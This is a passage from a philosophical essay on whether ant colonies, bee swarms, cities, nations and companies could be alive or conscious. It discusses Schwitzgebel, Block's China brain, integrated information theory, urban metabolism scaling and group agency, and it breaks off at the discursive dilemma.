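Friedman and Søvik (2019), in *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness*, use ant colonies to test theories of consciousness, rather than using a theory to find out whether colonies are conscious. They compare this to checking a scale. We normally trust a scale and use it to weigh things, which they call a forward test. If it gives different readings for the same block, we stop trusting it and check it with objects whose weight we know, which they call a reverse test. No theory of consciousness is established well enough for a forward test, so Friedman and Søvik ask whether each one implies, or at least allows, that an ant colony is conscious.

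Theories that tie consciousness to particular parts of the brain exclude colonies. Others tie it to patterns of activity, such as synchronised rhythms among neurons. Ant colonies also have rhythms, on scales from seconds to seasons, and like those in the brain they arise from interactions among many small units. A theorist who thinks rhythms matter in brains but not in colonies has to say why. One possible answer is that brain rhythms are much faster, but the theorist would then have to explain why speed matters.

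Andrew Barron and Colin Klein connect experience with a sense of space. They argue that insects have experiences because their brains combine information from the senses into a single model of the world from the animal's own position. Friedman and Søvik find it tempting to credit ant colonies with such a sense, because colonies use the land around the nest efficiently although no ant knows the whole plan. They add that colonies are subject to spatial illusions. In one experiment they cite, the foraging patterns of garden ants reproduced a version of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on which way the arrowheads at its ends point.

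This evidence is weak. The experimenters could reproduce the ants' illusion with a simple model of foraging, and scent trails can lead ants to food without anything in the colony representing where the colony is. Barron and Klein deny experience to box jellyfish because their nervous systems have no centre where information comes together. The same reason might exclude ant colonies, but Friedman and Søvik make the better point that Barron and Klein do not explain clearly what counts as a centre or why experience needs one.

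Friedman and Søvik also propose an experiment on moods in ant colonies. Honeybees shaken to simulate a predator's attack on the hive are more likely to treat an ambiguous smell as a bad sign, which some scientists take as evidence of something like anxiety. Similarly, researchers could train a whole ant colony to forage more after one signal and less after another, then disturb it and present a signal halfway between the two. If the colony foraged less than an undisturbed one, it would be natural to say that the individual ants, not the colony, had become cautious. Friedman and Søvik reply that caffeine acts only on some of a person's cells, yet we say that it affects the person.

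But ants, unlike brain cells, can plausibly be anxious themselves, so the moods of individual ants might explain the whole result. The evidence for anxiety in the colony itself would be stronger if a colony showed the bias but none of its ants did when tested alone.

Some versions of the free-energy principle link awareness to the ability to predict far ahead, and ant colonies prepare for conditions months away. Friston has said it is unclear whether a colony considers alternatives to what actually happens. Natural selection could have built these preparations into the ants' behaviour without the colony representing the future at all, as it did with the preparations some bacteria make.

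Friedman and Søvik take no position on whether colonies are conscious. If colonies meet a theory's requirements for consciousness, Friedman and Søvik ask supporters of the theory who don't believe that colonies are conscious to explain why it is still plausible. They ask supporters who do believe it to say what a colony's experience is like and how separate insects can produce a single experience.

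The comparison with the scale is flawed because nobody knows whether an ant colony is conscious, so the test cannot show that a theory is wrong. The test is still useful for working out what a theory implies about colonies, which many of its supporters have never considered.

Colonies are also a hard case for biopsychism, the view that all living things have experiences. Biopsychists must either accept that a colony is a living thing, and so has experiences, or explain why it is only a collection of living things when a human body, which is also a collection of living cells, counts as a living thing. They could require the parts of a living thing to be in physical contact, but it is hard to see why closing the gaps between ants should produce a feeling. Biological naturalism avoids the problem because it allows that some living things feel nothing.

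### What would a colony's experience be like?

In the volume edited by Fonseca and Cichoski, the philosopher Luke Roelofs asks what an ant colony would experience if it had a mind. Roelofs has argued elsewhere that smaller conscious minds can make up larger ones.

For Roelofs, the brain of a colony's mind would be all the ants' brains together with the signals that connect them, such as scent trails and taps of the antennae. The queen does not control it, since she is more like a reproductive organ than a brain. The colony's body consists of the ants, their eggs and the nest. Information in a colony travels with the ants, so what the colony could think would depend heavily on where the ants were, whereas a person can do sums while lying still.

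On Roelofs's account, a colony shares its ants' experiences rather than having a separate mind. It shares them to the extent that they respond to and influence what happens elsewhere in the colony, and work together. For example, many ants might notice that food is running short and release a scent that sends more workers out to forage. Each ant also notices other things, such as the trail under its feet and the ants ahead of it, but these differ from ant to ant and have little effect on the colony as a whole. The ants' shared awareness of the shortage reinforces itself and changes what the colony does. The colony might therefore feel a single hunger blended from thousands of small experiences, without being aware of each ant's contribution, just as we are not aware of each neuron's.

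This suggests limits on what colonies perceive. A scout bee may see a nest hole's size and colour and feel how warm it is, but her dance conveys only its direction, distance and overall quality. The swarm's perception of the hole, if any, is probably much simpler than the scout's. Roelofs also considers theories on which information becomes conscious when it is available throughout a system. A honeybee colony comes closest to this when choosing a nest, so it might be inattentive for most of the year and fully alert only when it has to find a home. Ants communicate largely by trails that one ant reads at a time, which might make their colonies' experience slower and vaguer, more like touch or smell than sight.

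An ant colony probably doesn't imagine things or think about the past, because few of its states represent absent things without leading directly to action. It is also unlikely to separate perceiving, wanting and acting as we do, since every ant does all three. When invaders enter the nest, an alarm scent both signals the danger and starts the defence. This resembles fear, and Roelofs suspects that a colony's experience would consist more of such feelings than of images.

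Roelofs thinks that someone who already counted every ant's welfare would probably not have to add the colony's welfare, because it would be the same welfare seen as a whole.

All this depends on individual ants having experiences, since otherwise the colony has none to share. Even if ants do have experiences, we could explain the colony's behaviour just as well by supposing that only the ants feel anything. José Carlos Camillo, another contributor to the volume, makes a similar point about people. Psychologists have good evidence that remembering in a group differs from remembering alone, but the only consciousness involved may be each person's own. Roelofs's description is a reasonable guess about what a colony would feel if it felt anything, but the chapter offers little new evidence that it does.

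Maria Luiza Iennaco and Daniel Friedman, also in the Fonseca and Cichoski volume, look for ways to measure colonies. They start from a proposal by Birch and colleagues that animals' experience varies along five dimensions: how much detail they perceive, how richly they evaluate things, how unified their experience is at one time, how well it holds together over time, and how aware they are of themselves as distinct from the world. They then look for matching features of colonies, suggesting a colony's general level of alarm or activity for evaluation, and how closely its parts work together for unity.

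With several dimensions, nobody has to rank ants, bees and people on a single scale. Biologists have had to give up such a scale for insect societies because features they once expected to increase together often do not. For instance, colonies with several kinds of worker may be large or small.

But the five dimensions describe how the experiences of conscious animals differ. A high level of alarm is evidence of strong feelings in a colony only if we already know that the colony has feelings. Iennaco and Friedman connect the two sets of measurements through active inference, which cannot show that a colony has feelings because it applies equally well to a steam engine's governor. They acknowledge that even a complete set of measurements might not settle the philosophical question.

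### Can a conscious thing have conscious parts?

Some philosophers and scientists hold an anti-nesting principle, the view that a conscious thing cannot be made up of conscious parts. If bees are conscious, this implies, without any need for measurement, that the hive is not.

While defending functionalism in the 1960s, Hilary Putnam held that being in pain is a matter of functional organisation. He added a rule that nothing capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that are each capable of feeling it, in order to exclude "swarms of bees as single pain-feelers". Schwitzgebel objects that Putnam never says why it would be absurd for a swarm to feel pain, or why bees could not evolve to form a swarm that does. If pain depends on organisation, it is strange to disqualify a system that has the right organisation because its parts can also feel pain.

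Putnam's rule also excludes pain in a swarm only if individual bees can feel pain. If they cannot, the rule does not apply, and a swarm with the right organisation would feel pain.

In Ned Block's objection, as Schwitzgebel retells it, tiny conscious beings enter your brain. Each takes over the work of a neuron, or part of one, and does it perfectly. You go on talking, working and complaining of headaches. But your brain now consists of conscious parts, so by Putnam's rule you no longer feel anything.

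A defender of Putnam's rule could reply that the story is too fanciful for our reactions to it to count for much. Biopsychism raises the same problem without such a story. If every living cell has feelings, including pain, then human beings consist of parts that can feel pain, and Putnam's rule implies that human beings cannot feel pain. Biopsychists therefore have to reject the rule, so they cannot use it to deny that a hive feels pain.

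Patients who have lost the use of one brain hemisphere are another hard case for anti-nesting principles, which deny that a conscious being can have conscious parts. These patients can remain conscious after losing either hemisphere, so each seems able to support experience without the other. The philosopher James Blackmon has used such cases to argue that an ordinary brain may contain several minds at once. If he is right, anti-nesting principles are false of humans, the beings whose consciousness we are surest of. A defender could reply that a hemisphere gains experiences of its own only when it is separated from the other. But then a part's experiences depend on what it is connected to, and the defender has to explain which connections matter.

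The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory says that a system is conscious to the degree that it integrates information, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). When one integrated system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious, a rule Tononi calls the exclusion postulate. Under this rule, a bee and its colony cannot both be conscious, and which one is depends on whether the bee's brain or the colony integrates more information.

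Under the exclusion postulate of integrated information theory, the colony's Φ must be compared with that of each ant's brain. Nobody has calculated either, but the individual ant could easily have the higher Φ, because hundreds of thousands of neurons in its brain exchange signals many times a second, while ants meet far less often and pass far less information to one another. Friedman and Søvik suggest that the theory may favour the colony because a working colony should have a higher Φ than the same ants kept apart, but that comparison leaves out the Φ of each ant's brain.

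Tononi defends the postulate by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things than we need, and to the apparent absurdity of a new mind arising whenever two people talk. Schwitzgebel finds neither reason convincing. It is unclear which minds we "need", just as it is unclear whether a hydrogen atom is an unnecessary addition once we accept its proton and electron. Tononi also attributes a tiny amount of consciousness to a single photodiode, so he is in a poor position to reject a group mind because it sounds absurd.

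Schwitzgebel's main objection imagines an election with so many voters and ballot measures, organised in such a way, that the electorate as a whole integrates more information than any voter's brain. By the exclusion postulate, the electorate is then conscious and the voters are not. This change must happen at the exact point where the electorate's integrated information exceeds that of the voters' brains. A single extra ballot could therefore end every voter's experience without changing anything in their brains or behaviour.

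Supporters of the theory can say that no real election comes close, because votes flow only from the voters to the total, and the theory assigns no integrated information to a system without feedback. This makes the example less urgent, but the problem remains because Schwitzgebel can add as much feedback as the theory requires. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch have accepted a similar result, in which gradually wiring two people's brains together suddenly replaces both of their minds with one new mind.

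Such a switch would occur more naturally in a swarm than in an election, since scouts constantly respond to one another. If a signal between two bees on a branch raised the colony's Φ slightly above a single bee's, a scout inspecting a hollow tree a kilometre away might stop feeling anything, even though nothing in its brain or behaviour had changed. A theory that implies this could be right, but it would need much stronger support than the wish to avoid attributing minds to groups.

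One can doubt that colonies have experiences without accepting an anti-nesting principle. A honeybee's brain has about a million neurons in a space smaller than a grain of rice, while the bees in a swarm share little more than where a possible nest site is, how good it is, and when to stop dancing. If experience requires rich and rapid exchange among the parts of a system, a colony may have too little of it. This reason for doubt applies whether or not the bees themselves are conscious. It would not apply to a colony whose members communicated as quickly and fully as neurons do, like the insects inside the heads of Schwitzgebel's imaginary aliens.

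## Cities and nations

Cities and nations, like bee colonies, are made up of living things, but we are much surer that people have experiences than that bees do. Cities take in food and fuel, repair themselves and get rid of waste, and the people of a nation exchange enormous amounts of information. Both therefore have features that some theories treat as the basis of experience, yet hardly anyone believes that a nation has a group mind.

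### What a city takes in and puts out

The engineer Abel Wolman (1965) wrote *The Metabolism of Cities* about American cities at a time when many people were worried about water shortages and pollution. He estimated what an imaginary city of a million people would take in and put out each day, as if it were an organism. *The Changing Metabolism of Cities* (Kennedy, Cuddihy and Engel-Yan, 2007) gives his intake figures as 625,000 tons of water, 9,500 tons of fuel and 2,000 tons of food. According to CityLab's *Left Behind* (2017), he attributed 120 gallons of sewage and four pounds of refuse a day to each resident, which comes to about 500,000 tons of sewage and 2,000 tons of refuse for the whole city. About four-fifths of the water left as sewage, and the rest was lost in other ways, such as watering lawns.

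Most of a city's energy never passes through a human body. Wolman's figure for fuel comes to about 8.6 kilograms per person per day. If a kilogram releases 40 megajoules, each resident accounts for about 4,000 watts, roughly 40 times what a person's body uses.

Other researchers have since measured the metabolism of real cities. Those who studied Brussels in the 1970s included the excrement of its cats and dogs in their estimates. Kennedy and colleagues count growth as part of a city's metabolism, because much of what enters a city stays there. Vienna's buildings and infrastructure, for example, contain about 350 tonnes of material per resident.

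### Do cities scale like animals?

Biologists relate the metabolic rates of animals and ant colonies to their mass with a power law, and researchers have found similar laws for cities. *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* gives the formula that Luís Bettencourt and colleagues proposed, using data from the United States, Germany and China:

Y = Y₀Nᵝ

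Here *N* is a city's population, *Y* is the quantity of interest, such as total wages, and *Y*₀ is a constant for a given date. If β is below 1, large cities have less *Y* per person than small ones, and if it is above 1, they have more. The table's exponents come from *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008), except for household consumption, which comes from *Urban regulatory focus*.

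| Quantity | β | How much more a city ten times as large has |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations | 0.77 | 5.9 times |
| Household water and electricity use | 1 | 10 times |
| Total wages | 1.12 | 13 times |
| New patents | 1.27 | 19 times |

The exponent for petrol stations is close to the three-quarters that biologists often find for metabolic rate. Road surface and the length of electrical cables also have exponents below 1, and *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* compares these quantities to metabolism in animals. But it classes cities separately from organisms because wages, patents and crime grow faster than population. People also walk faster in large cities than in small ones, whereas elephants live more slowly than mice.

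Household water and electricity resemble what an animal takes in more closely than petrol stations do. Their use rises in proportion to a city's population, just as energy use in an unorganized group of ants would rise in proportion to the number of ants.

These laws also may not describe how a single city grows. Suppose a town has 100,000 people on 20 square kilometres, and a city has a million people on 100. The land area of each grows in proportion to its population, so the exponent for each is 1. But the city has ten times as many people on only five times as much land, so comparing the two on a single date would give an exponent of about 0.7, which could wrongly suggest that the town will become denser as it grows.

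Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, found this mismatch in real data. Across 19 cities, built-up area scaled with population with exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7, although each city's area had grown roughly in proportion to its population. Across 363 US metropolitan areas in 2006, total wages scaled with population with an exponent of 1.13. Within individual areas over time, the exponent averaged 4 to 5, presumably in part because wages also rise over time for other reasons.

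They think the law for animals is easier to interpret because animals of different sizes face similar constraints in moving energy and materials around their bodies. Cities differ in their histories, geography and planning, so a large city is not just a small one scaled up. These laws are therefore poor evidence that a city is a single living thing.

### Does a city metabolise?

A city metabolises in Boden's weak sense if its residents are part of it, since without energy they would die or leave. The buildings alone could stand empty for centuries, much as a car lasts without fuel. A city also stores its own energy, in places such as fuel depots and food warehouses, and uses it to power its activities, so it seems to metabolise in the middle sense too.

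It is less clear whether a city metabolises in the strong sense. Residents use energy and materials to build and repair the city, and they train the mechanics who maintain it, which no part of a steam engine can do. But strong metabolism includes making the molecules of one's own body, and in a city this happens only inside people and other living things. Boden notes that the abstract idea of autopoiesis can apply to a whole society, but says that a society is not a living organism, even though its members are alive.

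Fischer-Kowalski (1998) notes in *Society's Metabolism* that a bird may be unable to breed without a nest, but biologists do not count the twigs it collects as part of its metabolism. If a city's roads and buildings are like a nest, the only strong metabolism in the city is that of its residents and other organisms.

That alone wouldn't disqualify the city, any more than it disqualifies a bee colony. Fischer-Kowalski explains that biologists dispute whether anything regulates the flow of energy and materials at the level of a group, and not just through its individual members. A city has some regulation of this kind. For example, a water authority may raise prices in a drought, and thousands of households then use less without consulting one another. But this regulation works through people's decisions, so it is still debatable whether the city or its residents are doing the regulating.

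*Understanding, Implementing, and Tracking Urban Metabolism Is Key to Urban Futures* describes urban metabolism as a metaphor. Engineers can use the metaphor to track water and waste whether or not a city is alive.

According to Schwitzgebel, the philosopher Paul Churchland counts as living any partly closed system that uses its existing order, and the energy flowing through it, to maintain or increase that order. Churchland accepts that beehives, cities and the whole biosphere meet this definition. He also suggests that consciousness is a more sophisticated form of the same process, in which a system uses energy to gain information, including information about itself. Schwitzgebel thinks these claims together imply that cities or countries are conscious, though Churchland does not say so. The implication depends mainly on the claim about information, since a forest also uses energy to maintain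 its order.

### From rabbits to the United States

Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, the United States probably has experiences. By "the United States" he means a physical thing spread out over space, with people as some or all of its parts. He starts from the view, held by most materialists, that rabbits have experiences because their brains and bodies are a lot like ours. Most materialists also think that beings from other planets with very different bodies could have experiences, if they had evolved naturally and behaved much as we do.

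He then describes two such species. The supersquids live in the oceans of a planet near the star Sirius. Each has a head and a thousand tentacles, and most of its brain is in the tentacles. Its nerves carry signals as light, which is fast enough to keep the scattered parts working together. Supersquids are as intelligent as people, write philosophy about consciousness, and report a single stream of experience.

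Supersquids can also detach their tentacles, which swim away to hunt while exchanging light signals with one another and with the head. Each animal signals on its own wavelength, so its thoughts stay private even when its tentacles mingle with a neighbour's. Detaching the tentacles hardly disturbs the animal's thinking, so it would be odd if doing so ended its experience. Schwitzgebel concludes that a conscious being does not have to be in one piece.

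In the story, the antheads come from a planet near the star Antares and look like woolly mammoths. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. No insect knows who Shakespeare was, but their interactions produce an animal that appreciates his plays. Antheads take about ten times as long as we do to think. They visit Earth, go to school, take jobs and win elections, and everyone except a few philosophers assumes that they are conscious. If that is right, a conscious being can consist of many separate animals. The anti-nesting rules of Putnam and Tononi might imply that antheads are not conscious, but Schwitzgebel finds no good reason to accept those rules.

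Nations may not be as intelligent as antheads, so he next considers squidbits, which are built like supersquids but are only about as clever as rabbits. Anyone who thinks rabbits have experiences should say the same of squidbits. If their limbs learned over many generations to feed and look after themselves, until the central body did little except produce more limbs, biologists might call the central body a queen and the limbs her colony. There seems to be no sharp point at which the individual would have become a group.

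Finally, Schwitzgebel argues that the United States has the features that materialists usually think make brains special. It responds flexibly to opportunities and threats. For example, its army goes around mountains, and its astronomers watch for asteroids that might hit Earth. It monitors itself, since the Census Bureau counts the population and the Pentagon keeps track of the army. It also communicates with other nations, sometimes by threatening them. Schwitzgebel doubts that all this involves less information or coordination than a hamster's behaviour.

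This step is weaker than the earlier ones. We credit supersquids with experience largely because they talk about having it, as we do. The United States also makes statements about itself, and some express feelings, such as a congressional resolution declaring hatred of tyranny. But the people who write these statements have feelings and know how to describe them, so the statements are weak evidence that the country feels anything. We credit rabbits with experience even though they don't report any feelings, because they resemble us in ways that a nation does not.

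One can also avoid the conclusion by denying that rabbits have experiences. Some philosophers hold that experience requires language, which would exclude rabbits, dogs and human infants. Schwitzgebel thinks this greatly exaggerates the difference between us and our nearest relatives. He adds that a language requirement might not exclude the United States, which issues threats and describes itself in English.

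### Is a nation an organism?

Schwitzgebel doubts that a thing has to be an organism to be conscious, but he also argues that nations may be organisms. They maintain homeostasis, keeping their internal conditions fairly steady. Farmers grow food for others, lorries distribute it, and import companies bring in more. Doctors treat the sick, soldiers defend the borders, and rubbish collectors remove the waste. Government coordinates some of this, and much of the rest happens without central direction, as it does in an animal's body.

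Nations also reproduce by splitting. The United States and several other countries split off from Great Britain, and the United States nearly split in two in the 1860s. The new countries keep traits of the old one, such as its language and much of its law, and these traits can affect how well they do and whether they split again. Such splitting is closer to biological reproduction than one candle flame lighting another is. Schwitzgebel suggests that by Godfrey-Smith's criteria for things that can evolve by natural selection, the United States is an intermediate case, comparable to a sponge.

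The comparison with cell division has limits. Countries also form by merging, as the Italian states did in the nineteenth century, and they copy laws from countries they never belonged to. Few nations split often enough for selection among them to shape complicated organs, as it has in animals. So nations reproduce in a loose sense, but this does little to show that they feel anything, since sponges reproduce in a fuller sense and have no nervous system.

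### Counting connections

Schwitzgebel estimates how much information people in the United States exchange by comparing them with the neurons in a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with an average of 10³ connections each, so it has

10¹¹ × 10³ = 10¹⁴ connections

The United States has only about 3 × 10⁸ people, but each of their eyes contains about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. Counting one eye per person, this makes 3 × 10¹⁶ cells. Most of what people see from day to day is the result of human activity, such as streets, screens and other people's faces. Even if only 1/300 of the stimulation counts as one person passing information to another, the total is

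3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ × 1/300 = 10¹⁴

which equals the number of connections in a brain. He also considers internet video. If 1/300 of the population, or a million people, are watching it at a million bits per second each, they receive 10¹² bits per second in total.

The match between the two totals is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on choosing the fraction 1/300. Counting light-sensitive cells is also generous, since neighbouring cells often register nearly the same thing. The optic nerve carries signals from the eye to the brain along only about a million fibres, and counting those instead reduces the total to 10¹², a hundredth of the number for the brain. Looking at a wall that someone painted ten years ago also hardly counts as exchanging information with the painter, even though the wall is the result of human activity.

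A lower total might still be enough for experience. Schwitzgebel points out that a mouse has fewer than 10⁸ neurons, so if mice have experiences, experience does not need close to 10¹⁴ connections. With a thousand connections per neuron, a mouse would have at most 10¹¹, which is below even the reduced figure for the United States.

Consciousness probably depends on how information is organised rather than on how much there is. He accepts that a computer download would not be conscious, however large it was. The information has to guide the behaviour of the whole system, and perhaps also let the system monitor itself. A million people watching a million different films receive a lot of information, but very little of it affects what the country does. The arithmetic therefore shows only that the United States has enough information. The case for its having experiences rests on how it responds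 to events and monitors itself.

### The population of China as a brain

In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block used a similar idea to argue against functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what they do in a system, whatever the system is made of. As Schwitzgebel describes it, Block imagined organising the people of China into a network that works like the neurons in a human brain. Functionalism seems to imply that this network would have experiences. Block thought that was absurd, and took it as a reason to think that experience requires more than the right organisation, such as human biology or something like it.

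China had a little under a billion people when Block wrote, so each person would have to do the work of about a hundred neurons in a human brain, unless a simpler network were enough. This practical problem does not affect Block's argument, which is only about what would follow if people could form such a network.

Block and Schwitzgebel agree that some popular theories of the mind, including functionalism, imply that a large group of people could be conscious. Block is more confident that the group would feel nothing than he is in functionalism, so he rejects functionalism. Schwitzgebel does not trust our sense of absurdity here, because physics and cosmology have also turned out to be very strange. He also reports that surveys of ordinary people's views on group consciousness gave more mixed results than he expected.

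His main reply is that common sense does not favour biology as clearly as Block supposes. If we rely on common sense to exclude the Chinese network, we should also rely on it for intelligent aliens, whom we would judge to have experiences even if they had no neurons. Anyone who includes the aliens but excludes the network has to say what neurons and alien brains share that groups of people lack. The philosopher John Searle says that a conscious system needs the same "causal powers" as a brain, but does not explain how to tell which systems have them.

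Biological naturalists now say more about this than Searle did. Godfrey-Smith, for example, points out that neurons change whenever they are active. But this is a weak reason to exclude a network of people, because people also change whenever they are active. What someone has just eaten or how well they slept can affect what message they pass on.

A person could also treat the two cases differently. The Chinese network would copy the organisation of a brain much more closely than the United States does, so a functionalist should consider it the better candidate for experience. But the network would be artificial and have no history of its own. If a system's states get their meaning from its past dealings with the world, the United States is the better candidate because it has a long history.

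### Speed, meaning and usefulness

The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that consciousness depends on groups of neurons exchanging large amounts of information in close synchrony. He was trying to explain why consciousness stays inside the head even though notebooks and other tools can be part of a person's thinking. The people of the United States interact far more slowly than neurons do, so if consciousness requires this kind of synchrony, the country has no experiences.

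Schwitzgebel accepts that Clark may be right about animals on Earth, but doubts that this requirement applies to every possible being. He imagines planet-sized aliens whose signals take hours to travel between parts of the brain. If they behaved as intelligently as we do, only more slowly, it would seem arbitrary to deny them experience. This is a good reply to the claim that slow experience is impossible. But because the aliens are imaginary, they give us no reason to think that slow experience is possible under the actual laws of nature. If experience depends on physical details of how brains work, speed could be one of them.

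The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a conscious being's states must represent things without depending on anyone else's mind. He objected in correspondence that the United States does not meet this condition, because its states have meaning only through people's minds. A thermometer's mercury level represents the temperature because people use it that way, and nobody thinks this makes the thermometer conscious. Similarly, a census total represents the population only because people understand it.

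Schwitzgebel answers that people use thermometers from outside, while citizens are parts of the nation. The antheads' thoughts about Shakespeare depend on the insects inside them, and we would not call those thoughts borrowed. The difference between users and parts is real, but the insects know nothing about Shakespeare, whereas a census official understands what the total means. The nation's representation of its population therefore depends on a mind that already has the same information.

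Daniel Dennett made the more practical objection that calling the United States conscious was misleading, because its behaviour is much poorer than a person's and its organisation is very different. Schwitzgebel replies that the country does more things than any one person, and that we can be careful about what we infer. If the United States is angry, it cannot feel blood rushing to its head. It can denounce another country at the United Nations and impose an embargo, but we need not claim to know what that feels like. Dennett's advice may be sensible for historians and journalists, who gain little by attributing feelings to nations, but it does not settle whether nations have feelings.

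### Abilities that belong to the citizens

David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, that the United States might lack experiences because its impressive abilities come mostly from the people in it and only slightly from how they interact. The suggestion has some appeal. If an anthead contained just two intelligent creatures, who steered it by talking to each other, we might credit each of them with a mind but see no reason to credit the anthead with a third.

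Schwitzgebel replies that the United States may have complex abilities that do come from how people interact, and that conscious beings may also get many of their abilities from their parts. For example, a rabbit's visual system does most of the processing needed to spot a snake, then passes the result to the rest of the brain. Some theories of human consciousness similarly hold that specialised systems do most of our thinking and compete to have their results broadcast throughout the brain. He adds that two creatures exchanging a few words are very unlike 300 million people exchanging vast amounts of information.

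Markets support the first of these replies. When frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop, the price rises and millions of Americans drink a little less coffee, many without having heard of the frost. No individual works out how much less each person should drink. But in most of the examples that make the United States look like a thinking being, such as deciding to go to war or announcing a position on a treaty, particular officials have considered the options and understood the decision. The nation looks most like a mind when its officials do the thinking, and much less like one when its abilities come from the interaction of millions of people, as in the coffee market. The swarm of bees choosing a nest is in one way a better case, because the swarm compares sites that most scouts have never compared.

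### Kammerer's principle

In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher François Kammerer developed a similar thought into a new anti-nesting principle. Roughly, a group has no experiences if it acts as if it were conscious only because some of its members are consciously thinking about the group. More precisely, the principle applies if some member's role requires conscious thoughts about the whole, and the whole would lose the organisation that normally produces experience if nobody played such a role.

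The principle handles several cases well. It may rule out a conscious United States, because an ambassador has to think about the country to represent it. It allows an anthead to be conscious, because the insects in it do not know that it exists. It also allows you to be conscious if tiny beings take over the work of your neurons without thinking about you. A car with a driver does not count as a second conscious being, because the car goes where it does only because of the driver's thoughts about it.

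Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that the principle may not apply to the United States as he defines it. He would include residents, their computers and perhaps the air between them, but not the land or unharvested crops, whereas people who think about "the United States" may mean the government or the territory. This looks like a technicality, since an ambassador could quickly learn his definition. But he also points out that the principle allows other groups of people to have experiences, as long as their members need not think about the group. His main aim was to show that materialists should accept some conscious groups, and the United States was only his most promising example.

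A further objection concerns Leo, who works for a conscious group. He manages video from part of the Tonga Trench, which lets the group see that part. On Monday he does not know that the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out, but carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops working, but continues because he feels obliged to the group. His thoughts about the group are now arguably required for him to do his job. By Kammerer's principle, the group then stops seeing that part of the trench, although Leo handles the video exactly as he did on Monday. On Thursday he cheers up, and the group can see it again.

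Kammerer could reply that Leo's thoughts were never strictly required, since he did the same work on Monday without them. Schwitzgebel answers that if "required" is this strict, the principle may never apply to anything. Perhaps a being with no experiences could do an ambassador's job just as well, and Kammerer's own view seems to allow such beings. The principle therefore needs a definition of "required" that is neither too strict nor too loose, and it is hard to see how to choose one without asking which groups we want to exclude.

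Kammerer also argues, on grounds of simplicity, that we should not credit a group with experience if we can explain its behaviour by its members' mental states. Schwitzgebel objects that we could in principle explain a person's behaviour by what their cells do, and we do not conclude that the person has no experiences. Explanations in terms of the group can also be simpler. An army may land on a particular beach because that beach offers the best route to the capital, and an account of what every general and private was thinking would be much longer.

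The appeal to simplicity is more convincing as a point about evidence than as a rule about which things can be conscious. Each of us knows that people have experiences without inferring it from behaviour. For a nation, behaviour is our only evidence, and the experiences of its citizens, which nearly everyone already accepts, explain much of it. This removes much of the reason to think that the nation feels anything, though it does not prove that it feels nothing. Antheads are different because nothing in the insects' minds could explain an anthead's conversation about Shakespeare.

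### How much depends on life?

Schwitzgebel's argument depends little on whether nations are alive. He discusses homeostasis and splitting only to answer people who say that a nation is not an organism. A country whose people farm, repair their roads and found new colonies, but hardly ever communicate beyond the next village, would maintain itself and reproduce about as well as the United States does. His argument would give us no reason to think that it has experiences. Androids might exchange information and respond to events just as Americans do without metabolising or reproducing, and a materialist who ties experience to information processing would have as much reason to call their country conscious as to call the United States conscious.

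A defender of the metabolism condition can reject the android nation, but the condition does not block the argument about the actual United States. Rabbits, supersquids and antheads are all alive, and the United States consists largely of living people, who have about 3 × 10¹⁹ neurons between them. To exclude it on biological grounds, one would have to say that the whole country must metabolise as a unit, and then explain why its farms, power stations and builders do not count.

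A biological naturalist can more easily say that life is not sufficient for experience and that nations lack something else, such as fast enough communication or enough abilities that do not simply belong to their citizens. If the United States did have experiences, this would not show that experience can occur without metabolism, because its citizens would still metabolise.

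## Companies and other organisations

A company can outlive its founders. It replaces staff who leave, uses guards to protect its buildings and lawyers to protect its patents, and draws on its reserves in a bad year. Some companies also set up subsidiaries. Nations do similar things, but a company usually has clearer aims, and its board can adopt a position and act on it for years. Several philosophers conclude that companies have beliefs and intentions of their own, which raises the question of whether they also feel anything.

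### Does a company maintain itself?

Companies meet the conditions for life less well than cities do. Boden's weak sense of metabolism requires that a thing need energy to exist, and a company may not need even that, because one with no staff, premises or business can stay on an official register for years as long as somebody files the forms. A company's cash resembles the store of energy that the middle sense requires, except that money is useful only if somebody accepts it as payment. As in a city, strong metabolism happens only inside the members. Unlike worker bees, which soon die when cut off from their colony, a company's employees would go on living if it closed, and could find other jobs.

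Subsidiaries are a poor match for offspring. A new subsidiary may copy its parent's accounting system and habits, which is a kind of inheritance. But the parent can sell it to a rival or reabsorb it, and can buy a subsidiary that another company founded.

It is harder to say whether a company keeps itself going or whether this is only a way of describing what its members do. When directors fight a takeover, their wish to keep their own jobs may explain everything that happens. But a firm could survive even if nobody in it were trying to preserve it. One employee might recruit staff, another chase unpaid bills and a third renew the lease, each only for a salary, and the way their jobs fit together would keep the firm going. This is self-maintenance in a loose sense, and more than a figure of speech. But a candle flame also keeps itself going, so this gives us little reason to think that the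 firm feels anything.

### What makes a group an agent

Beliefs and intentions might be better evidence of a mind. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, the philosopher Christian List (2015) defines an agent as anything that has states representing how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on the second in light of the first. A firm or a court can be an agent in this sense. The shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket do not form one, and neither do two people carrying a piano downstairs, whose individual intentions explain what they do.

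Even a thermostat minimally fits this definition. List thinks we gain nothing by calling it an agent, since a simpler mechanical explanation is available. Calling a firm an agent is useful, because successful economic theories treat firms as having beliefs and aims. List argues that we should normally accept that the things our best theories refer to exist, and therefore that some groups are agents.

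Individualists reply that such talk is shorthand for what people do. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue against them using a puzzle about voting called the discursive dilemma.

### Three judges and one verdict

*Paradoxes* illustrates the puzzle with an example that Kornhauser and Sager published in 1986. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable (r) if and only if the defendant had a contractual duty not to do a certain thing (p) and did it (q). The judges vote as follows:

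| | Was there a duty? (p) | Did the defendant do it? (q) | Is the defendant liable? (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

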